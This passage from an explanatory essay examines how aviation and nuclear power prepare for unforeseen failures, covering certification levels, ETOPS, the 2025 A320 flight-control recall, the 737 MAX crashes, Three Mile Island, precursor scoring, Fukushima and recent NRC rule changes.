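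Perrow admitted that he might have classified some systems as complex and tightly coupled partly because they had many accidents. Leveson and colleagues add that his classification fits the accident record badly. He rates airliners as complex and tightly coupled, but they have few accidents, while mining, which he rates as simpler, has historically been very dangerous.

In a fairer test, engineers would score the complexity and coupling of many systems without knowing their accident records, and other researchers would score how well each organisation follows the five habits. They would then count dangerous events over several years, using one definition and automatic records where possible, and compare systems with similar hazards. Perrow would have the better case if complex, tightly coupled systems still had many more dangerous events when their organisations were excellent, and the high-reliability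 researchers would if the difference largely disappeared. Following organisations that redesign a system but keep the same staff and management would also help to separate the effect of the design from that of the people.

Such a study could measure common near misses much better than the rarest disasters. To estimate the chance of a disaster, someone would still have to judge how often a near miss turns into one, and that depends on whether the remaining safeguards share a weakness.

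## How aviation prepares for failures nobody foresaw

The makers, operators and regulators of airliners apply all four defences, each at set stages in an aircraft's life. The elevator aileron computer (ELAC) on the Airbus A320 has been through nearly all of these stages, up to a worldwide recall in November 2025. It moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft.

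### Designing and approving a flight-control computer

Before designing such a computer in detail, engineers list the ways its functions could go wrong and rate each by its effect. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be and how strictly developers must check any software that could cause it.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
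| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries or deaths, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The number 100 was arbitrary, and a modern aircraft may well have more. Regulators also expect designers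 to ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

A violent elevator movement at cruising speed can break an aircraft, so software that could command one belongs in level A of DO-178C, the usual standard for such software. The standard sets 71 objectives for that level. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement. They must also test that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program lowers the nose only when the aircraft is both slow and climbing, the tests must include one case where changing only the speed condition changes the result, and another where changing only the climb condition does.

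Testing cannot show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, so the standard does not give software a failure rate. Engineers calculate the rate for hardware faults and accept software that has met the objectives for its level. This compromise is sensible, but it makes the billion-hour figure partly a judgement about how carefully people worked. A program can also meet every objective and still do harm if its requirements are wrong.

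In flight tests, pilots deliberately stall the aircraft, shut down engines and switch off flight-control computers. A test programme usually lasts a few thousand hours, so by the rule of three it can only rule out failures more common than about one in 1,000 hours. It is mainly useful for checking whether the aircraft behaves as the calculations and simulators predicted.

### From a fault report to a binding order

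Once the aircraft is in service, airlines monitor its flight data and must report certain faults to the regulator. The manufacturer collects reports from all its customers, so it may see a pattern that no single airline could. Pilots can also report problems through NASA's confidential reporting scheme.

An independent agency investigates serious events. Under international rules, the sole purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, and the courts deal with blame. The manufacturer's engineers take part because they know the design best, but they don't lead the investigation.

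An investigating agency can only recommend changes, but a regulator can order them through an airworthiness directive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) states that nobody may operate an affected aircraft except as the directive requires.

### Protection that does not depend on the cause

Some aircraft features help no matter what has gone wrong. The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). The two types use different hardware and software, so one design error is less likely to disable both. If the ELACs fail, the spoiler elevator computers can move the elevators. A backup helps only if something detects that the first computer is wrong and switches over in time.

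The computers can also fall back on simpler control modes. Normally they prevent the pilots from banking too steeply or raising the nose too far. If they lose some of the sensor readings they need, they drop some of these limits, and in the simplest mode the pilot's sidestick moves the control surfaces directly. If every computer stops, the pilots can keep the aircraft roughly under control with the rudder pedals and a mechanical trim wheel while they try to restart one. A simpler mode needs less information, so fewer faults can disrupt it. But the crew may lose a familiar protection when they most need it, as happened on Air France 447.

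Safety margins also protect against failures nobody foresaw. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. The extra strength helps whether a gust, pilot error or a software error causes the excess load, as long as the load stays within the margin.

Airlines also train crews to keep the aircraft flying before diagnosing a fault. Pilots learn this as "aviate, navigate, communicate". The crew of Qantas 32 could follow it despite damage that no checklist covered.

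### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

In 1953 the United States restricted twin-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes of an airport, flying on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and an aircraft that had lost one needed somewhere to land before it lost the other. Jet engines proved much more reliable. Under rules known as ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards), regulators began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

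Permission to fly twin-engine aircraft on routes far from a diversion airport depends on the record of the aircraft and its engines in service. For diversions of up to 120 minutes, US rules require the worldwide fleet to have no more than about one engine shutdown in 20,000 engine hours. The limit is one in 50,000 for diversions of up to 180 minutes, and one in 100,000 for longer ones. Airlines also have to show that they can maintain the aircraft to the necessary standard. In 2014, EASA approved the Airbus A350 for diversions of up to 370 minutes.

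If each engine shuts down once every 50,000 hours on average, the chance that either engine stops during a ten-hour flight is about one in 2,500. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure in about 42 million flights.

This assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983, mechanics fitted oil plugs without their seals to all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three engines leaked oil and stopped, and the crew restarted one just in time to return to Miami. ETOPS rules therefore restrict the same mechanic from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. Engines can still fail together for other reasons. In 2001, an Air Transat A330 with a fuel leak lost both engines over the Atlantic and glided to a landing in the Azores. Everyone on board survived.

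ETOPS works well as staged release because engine shutdowns are frequent enough to measure. A hundred twin-engine aircraft flying 12 hours a day accumulate 100,000 engine hours in six weeks. Regulators have not always required a service record, though. In 1995 the FAA let the new Boeing 777 start with 180-minute approval based on extra testing, while European authorities at first limited it to 120 minutes.

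### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark, cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, when its nose suddenly dropped. The descent lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency, BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site that reproduces the US agency's text, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

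AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the fault report that JetBlue filed with the FAA. The airline's technical staff used flight recorder data to trace the movement to the second ELAC. They replaced it, and the system passed its tests. An airline working alone might reasonably have blamed one faulty unit and investigated no further.

Airbus then tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that this left only one candidate, a bit flip. A fast-moving particle passing through a microchip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which space-weather researchers call a single event upset.

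On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data" that the flight controls depend on. The JetBlue aircraft had been running the newest ELAC software, L104, and Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+. EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day. Airlines had to make the change before an aircraft's next flight, but they could first fly it empty up to three times to reach a workshop.

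About 6,000 aircraft were affected, or 60 per cent of the A320 family in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Most needed only the older software, but about 1,000 of the oldest also needed different hardware. Many airlines did the work overnight with little disruption, but Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled around 90 flights, and Avianca stopped selling tickets until 8 December. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

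Recalling 6,000 aircraft over a 100-foot drop was reasonable because another upset could have been far worse. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) gives the worst case as an elevator movement that exceeds the strength of the airframe. If all 6,000 aircraft had flown nine hours a day with the new software for a year, they would have flown about 20 million hours in total, and one upset in that time would be 50 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To meet the target, Airbus would have had to show that no more than one such upset in 50 could destroy an aircraft, and after a single event it had little evidence either way. The remedy was also quick, since the FAA estimated three hours of work per aircraft.

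A canary release would probably not have caught this fault. If it caused one upset in 20 million hours, 100 aircraft flying nine hours a day would take about 60 years on average to reveal it. The manufacturer found it within a month of the first known event by investigating with the recorder data and the airline's report.

FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update to protect against loss of control in flight. The recall therefore supports Perrow's warning that a new safeguard can create a new danger. When airlines removed L104, they also lost whatever protection it had added.

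### Whether the Sun was to blame

The solar explanation has not held up well. The day after the recall, Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer of the University of Surrey pointed out that radiation levels on 30 October were normal for the aircraft's altitude. In *Expert comment* (2025), they found Airbus's reference to "intense" solar radiation "somewhat puzzling". A large solar event raised radiation at cruising altitudes to almost ten times its normal level, but not until 11 November. In *Struck by a cosmic ray*, Dyer rules out solar activity as the cause of the JetBlue incident.

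SIDC considers the most plausible cause to be a bit flipped by a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, which could happen on an ordinary day. The evidence is indirect, because Airbus inferred a bit flip by eliminating the other scenarios it had tested. The preliminary text reproduced by NTSB Reports does not mention radiation. It lists "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor and describes the investigation as ongoing. In July 2026, EASA's new directive still described the ELAC malfunction as only a possible contributing factor.

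The evidence for a weakness in the software is stronger. EASA describes the problem as a susceptibility that a software update introduced. New software cannot stop particles from hitting a chip, but it can determine how the system responds. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how programmers on the Airbus A380's landing gear kept three copies of all critical data, so that the software could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, but says this is a guess.

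The BEA notice adds that the drop probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, cite this to argue that French experts pointed to the switchover and not to radiation. The two explanations are compatible, since a bit flip could have caused the switchover or occurred during it.

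Airbus and the regulators could act before settling any of this, because they could return to software without the new susceptibility. Airbus had handled an earlier case similarly. In 2008, one of three sensor units on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false spikes of data. The flight computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Investigators never established what triggered the fault in the sensor unit, but Airbus changed how the computers handled such spikes.

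### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had passed the same kind of certification, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Java on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Each time, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

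The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Indonesian investigators agreed with much of the technical criticism.

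Hazard analysis was the first defence to fail. The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. This design could pass review because Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as "major", and the principle about single failures applies to hazards classified as catastrophic. The classification assumed that pilots would correct the problem quickly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed FAA guidance when it assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, and that it did not examine repeated activations.

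The Indonesian report, as AIN (2019) quotes it, found these assumptions incorrect but consistent with industry guidelines, so experts outside Boeing might have accepted them too. But Boeing had its own evidence against them and did not act on it. The House Transportation Committee's full report describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic.

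Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. This made the pilots' expertise less useful, because they could not recognise the behaviour of a program they had never heard of. Incident reporting failed as well. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and stopped it by cutting power to the motor that MCAS controlled. They landed safely, but their maintenance log entry did not mention that step or the continuous stall warning, so the mechanics and the next crew did not learn how serious the problem had been.

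Independent review was weak because the FAA had delegated much of it to Boeing. US law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them, but Boeing pays them. During development, Boeing increased the largest tail movement that MCAS could command in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know this.

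After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Good Morning America reported that, according to the agency's own analysis, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years, or about one every three years, if nobody changed MCAS.

The same estimate could make a short delay look safe. If the fleet averaged 3,000 aircraft over those 45 years, fifteen crashes would mean one per 9,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. With fewer than 400 aircraft then in service, the chance of another crash in the next four months would have been a little over 1 per cent. The second crash came after just over four months, which suggests that the estimate was much too low, probably because it was based on overly optimistic assumptions about pilots.

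The FAA's choice was harder than in 2025 because there was no older version of MCAS to restore. It could only ground the aircraft until Boeing had a new design, which took 20 months. While the MAX kept flying, though, the main protection was the pilots' response, which the first crash had just called into question. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other regulators had.

Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors, as World of Aviation reported, and MCAS no longer activates repeatedly. Pilots must also train for such a failure in a simulator. A US law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems of this kind, gives the agency more control over the employees who work on its behalf, and orders a review of assumptions about how pilots react.

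These changes did not fix all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, much faster than it had responded in 2018. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that declare a new aircraft fit to fly, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

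### How much safer flying has become

IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. The accidents killed 244 people on board. Such totals vary greatly from year to year. In 2025, the Washington collision and the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad alone killed 305 people on board airliners.

The long-term improvement is much clearer. The MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the figure was one in 13.7 million, a nearly 40-fold drop in risk. The later period includes the Ethiopian crash. It also includes most of the pandemic, but calculating the risk per boarding allows for the drop in traffic.

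Nobody has worked out how much of this improvement is due to certification, monitoring, reporting and investigation. Engines, weather forecasts and navigation would have improved without them. But these practices also helped produce some of the most important equipment. For example, investigators kept finding that crews had flown working aircraft into mountains, so regulators required ground-warning devices.

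Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–2022 passengers in the least safe group of countries were about 36 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same types of aircraft, so aircraft design cannot explain most of the gap. Better oversight, maintenance and training probably explain part of it. But richer countries also have better airports and newer fleets, and the researchers grouped countries partly by their safety records, which exaggerates the gap.

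In 1997 the US government and airlines set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accidents and flight data and agrees on remedies. They credit its work with helping to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 83 per cent in about ten years. The risk did fall, but there was no similar group of airlines without the programme, so we can't tell how much of the fall it caused. Aviation's safety practices have very likely produced a large share of the long-term improvement in safety, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

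## How nuclear power prepares for failures nobody foresaw

The world has about 440 power reactors, and decades can pass between serious accidents, so nuclear operators have to learn mostly from smaller events. They must also keep cooling a reactor after shutting it down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and at first produces about 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat. Without cooling, the fuel can start to melt within hours, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011.

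### Five levels of defence

Reactor designers usually arrange their safeguards in five levels, which *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes. The examples in the table are for a water-cooled reactor.

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Builders use pipes much stronger than the normal pressure requires |
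| 2 | Correct a deviation early | An automatic system reduces power when the coolant gets too hot |
| 3 | Control an accident the designers planned for | A coolant pipe breaks, and emergency pumps send water to the core |
| 4 | Limit the damage in a worse accident | The emergency pumps fail too, and staff pump in fresh water from any source they can find |
| 5 | Protect people outside the plant | The authorities evacuate the area and control the sale of local food |

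The IAEA treats independence between levels of defence as essential. It also rejects the argument that a plant may keep running without one safeguard because the others remain. Independent levels are not feasible for a few events, such as a sudden rupture of the steel vessel around the core, so engineers rely on good materials, extra margins and regular inspection.

Independence makes safeguards easier to test. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure support the claim that a safeguard fails at most once in 100 demands. Three independent safeguards that each meet this limit would all fail together at most once in a million demands. Supporting the same claim for a single safeguard would take three million tests.

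### Starting a new reactor

Operators start a new reactor in stages. Before loading fuel, they run the coolant pumps until friction heats the water to its working temperature, so that leaks and faulty valves show up while nothing is radioactive. They then load the fuel with the control rods in place and let the chain reaction grow very slowly.

Operators starting a reactor can predict when the chain reaction will sustain itself. Suppose each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the last, with *k* below 1. A steady source of neutrons then produces a total of 1/(1 − *k*) times its own output, which is ten times at *k* = 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. Operators plot one divided by the neutron count, which falls to zero as *k* reaches 1 and the reaction sustains itself. They can therefore estimate that point before reaching it, and stop if the estimate does not match the calculation.

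After testing a new reactor at very low power, operators raise its output in steps, typically pausing near 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. During these pauses they may disconnect the turbine or shut down the reactor to check that the plant responds as expected. At Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the process took from October 2022, when fuel loading began, to May 2023, when the reactor first reached full power. Early tests revealed a vibrating pipe in the cooling system, which delayed the first chain reaction.

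Nobody breaks a main coolant pipe in a fuelled power reactor as a test, so the evidence for the third and fourth levels comes mostly from tests of separate parts, experiments on small reactors and calculation.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, which had been in commercial service for three months. The steam generators remove heat from the water that circulates through the core, so this water grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core. Up to then the reactor had responded as its designers intended.

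The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light helped to mislead them because it showed only the signal to the valve, not the valve's position. The company had installed it after a near miss a year earlier, when the same valve stuck open.

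Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had no gauge for the water in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. That level was rising, soon because water was boiling in the reactor and the steam was pushing water up into the tank. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not reduced the flow.

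More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information. The crew also explained away some good clues. The drain pipe below the relief valve was very hot, which should have suggested that the valve was open, but a leaking valve had kept the pipe hot for weeks. The written procedure was to close a backup valve when the pipe's temperature passed 130°F, but nobody had followed it.

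Shortly after 5 am, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators again followed their training and switched the pumps off to protect them. The backup valve was not closed until 6:22. Accounts differ on whether the idea came from a supervisor arriving for the next shift or from an engineer who asked about the valve by telephone, but either would have been new to the problem. The crew took nearly another hour to restore the full flow of water.

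About half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and people nearby received, on average, less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray.

The IAEA lists relief valves of this kind as an example of second-level equipment. At Three Mile Island, one such valve caused a third-level accident, and the operators then reduced the third-level defence. The levels were less independent than they looked, because the same people, with the same misunderstanding of the reactor's condition, could override several of them.

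### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, almost the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A false signal cut off feedwater, and the relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, recalls the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His crew also cut back the emergency water, but after about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed the backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, so it had much less heat to lose, and the core was unharmed.

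Some people at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger. On 1 November 1977, an engineer, Joe Kelly, suggested in a memo that the company warn its customers. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a colleague replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing. Three months later a more senior engineer asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the request got lost between departments. An engineer at another power company independently raised much the same concern, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants, and the company had not told its customers.

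A warning might still have had trouble reaching the control room at Three Mile Island. Staff with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, which could take months to circulate, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on them. The industry had also missed the lesson of a 1974 incident at Beznau in Switzerland, where operators discovered a stuck relief valve in about three minutes because an instrument showed its actual position.

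### What the industry changed

The commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence and that operators attend accredited training institutions, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's US trade group. In December 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It analyses events at all US plants and warns other plants about the important ones. It also inspects each plant, usually about every two years, with teams that include staff from rival companies.

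INPO cannot fine a company, but a poor rating can raise the company's insurance premiums. The companies also have a strong reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO keeps its ratings confidential. This probably makes plant staff more candid, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the system works.

Training also changed after Three Mile Island. The crew said they had never met the combination of readings they saw during the accident, in the plant or on a simulator. Many operators had trained on a simulator of a different plant. Under a 1987 federal rule, companies built full working copies of their own control rooms, where instructors can combine faults in ways no crew has seen before.

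The change most relevant to unforeseen failures was in the emergency procedures. Under the old ones, operators had to diagnose the event, such as a broken pipe or a failed pump, and then follow the instructions for it. If they diagnosed it wrongly, or if it had no procedure, the instructions they followed could make things worse. The new procedures start from symptoms. Operators repeatedly check a short list of basic conditions, such as whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core has enough cooling, and restore any that are in danger.

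For example, operators compare the coolant's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure. At normal pressure in a reactor like Three Mile Island's, water boils at about 342°C, but if the pressure falls by 40 per cent it boils at roughly 300°C. If the coolant is close to boiling, the operators keep the emergency pumps running, whatever the pressuriser shows and whether or not they know where the water is going. If the crew in 1979 had followed this rule, they could have saved the core without finding the stuck valve.

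A year after the accident, on 26 February 1980, an electrical fault at Crystal River in Florida opened a relief valve and disabled about 70 per cent of an important set of instruments. The operator left the emergency pumps on because there was too little information to justify stopping them. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the core stayed covered. One case is limited evidence, but it suggests that operators at one plant, at least, had learned the lesson.

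Symptom-based procedures help when the cause of a failure was unforeseen, but they depend on working instruments and on equipment that can restore the missing condition. They help less when an event disables either.

### Scoring near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares near misses by severity, which a count would not show. Plants must report certain events to the NRC, and its analysts then estimate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event normally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

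Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. The plant has two emergency generators that each fail once in 50 demands, and if both fail, there is a one in ten chance that the crew cannot restore power in time. The event's score is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 25,000. If mechanics had taken one generator apart for maintenance, the score would be 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 500. Real models cover a great many such combinations. When a safeguard has been out of order but no accident has started, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

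The only significant precursor since 1996 came from Davis-Besse again. In early 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through some 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the coolant. Earlier signs of trouble had included filters that kept clogging with rust. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until mid-February.

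If the lining had burst, coolant would have escaped as if from a broken pipe. The emergency pumps would have drawn water first from a tank, then from a sump at the bottom of the building where the escaped water collects. But debris might have blocked the sump's screen, and the pumps might have failed while drawing from the sump. The analysts combined these weaknesses with the damaged lid and got a score of 6 in 1,000.

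The combination mattered because the two probabilities multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lining had a 1 in 10 chance of bursting before anyone found the hole, and that the weakened cooling system would then have failed 6 times in 100. The chance of both failures would have been 6 in 1,000. If the cooling system had been sound and failed only once in 1,000 demands, that chance would have been 1 in 10,000.

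Adding up the scores gives a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents to expect from these events. The table does this for the NRC's list of significant precursors, which leaves out Three Mile Island because its core was damaged.

| Years | Significant precursors | Sum of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1979 | 13 | 0.39 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000–2024 | 1 | 0.006 |

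More than three-quarters of the first total comes from one event at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978. An instrument failure led to a loss of feedwater, and false readings delayed the operators' response. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about three in ten. An analyst who had added up the scores for those two years would not have been surprised by an accident in 1979.

The fall since then is strong evidence that US plants have become safer, although the scores cannot show how much INPO, the new procedures and better equipment each contributed. The scores also depend on the model, so they leave out any danger missing from it.

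The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors of all sizes from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them account for about 65 per cent of the combined risk, so the count is a poor measure of total risk. The report also notes 16 precursors involving emergency generators in three years, which equals the highest number on record. This is worth watching because plants need those generators when an outside event cuts off grid power.

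### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant, whose owner, TEPCO, had prepared for less than 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators, the switchboards that distributed power and many of the batteries, and it wrecked the pumps that used seawater to carry away heat.

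One cause had damaged nearly every level of defence. The site was too low to keep out the tsunami, the emergency cooling lacked power, and crews worked in the dark without working instruments. They took batteries from cars to get readings and used fire engines to pump water. Outside the plant, damaged roads and failed communications hampered the evacuation. Three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

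People had considered the danger of such a flood and set it aside. In 1996 the IAEA named floods among the hazards that could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more study before building defences.

At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami also disabled much of the cooling, but one outside power line survived. Workers hauled about nine kilometres of heavy cable into place by hand, a job no emergency plan had described, and repaired enough pumps to prevent a meltdown.

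After the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants in 2012 to prepare for losing all normal and emergency mains power and their usual source of cooling water, whatever the cause. These preparations could also help after a fire or an ice storm, whereas higher sea walls would help only against another tsunami. Plants now keep portable pumps and generators away from the main safety equipment, with connections for hoses and cables fitted in advance. Two national depots, in Tennessee and Arizona, can send more within about a day. The French power company EDF set up a rapid response force with similar equipment.

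This portable equipment can help no matter what caused the accident, but people have to move it and connect it in time, perhaps through debris or radiation. Fuel in Fukushima's Unit 1 reactor began to melt within a few hours of the tsunami, so portable pumps might have arrived too late. They would have been more likely to arrive in time at the other two reactors that melted down, where cooling lasted for more than a day.

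Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, who all worked for EDF, argue in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017) that the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth, though it raised many questions. Their view is reasonable if the plant's levels failed because they were not independent, but supporters could make the same argument after any accident. A better test is whether engineers can find such dependence before an accident. IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes a method for this, in which reviewers list what could threaten the safety functions of each level.

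### What the estimates leave out

Precursor scores rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is. Analysts list events that might start an accident, follow each one through the possible successes and failures of the safeguards, and add up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage.

The method is very good at finding weak points, because analysts can see which failure contributes most to the total. The total is much less reliable. The IAEA lists several things that are hard to quantify, including failures with a common cause, software reliability, the effect of an organisation's culture, and some kinds of human error. Operators who turn off a working safeguard because they have misunderstood the situation are especially difficult to model. Analysts also traditionally studied one reactor at a time, so they could miss a flood that strikes several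 together.

The historical record gives a rough check on estimates of core-melt risk. A large federal study in 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimates for newer plants are often below one in 100,000. Power reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three major accidents that melted or destroyed a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of three or more such accidents in that time is about 8 per cent at a rate of one in 20,000, and about 0.1 per cent at one in 100,000.

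The lower figure therefore cannot have been right for the world's reactors as a whole. It might be right for some of the best plants today, because their designs are very different from Chernobyl's and operators made improvements after each accident. The period since Fukushima is too short to tell, since about 6,500 reactor-years without a meltdown only rule out rates higher than about one meltdown per 2,200 reactor-years. Fukushima also counts as one accident in the record, although it destroyed three reactors. A common cause can damage several reactors at once, so the damage can be worse than a calculation for a single reactor suggests.

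### US rules since May 2025

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on licences for new reactors within 18 months. Supporters of the order argue that the agency had given too much weight to remote risks and too little to the drawbacks of delaying a useful source of energy.

By September 2026, the programme covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one proposal that ran to 553 pages. The proposed changes to licensing and oversight would apply to existing plants as well as new ones, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The NRC said it aimed to remove outdated requirements and base more of its rules on estimates of risk.

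Several rule changes affect how people look for unforeseen problems. In October, the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support a licence application with test data from government demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The Ariane 5 project failed to make this kind of comparison. Using existing evidence is a sensible way to save time if reviewers enforce the requirement. Another rule from the same month is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year.

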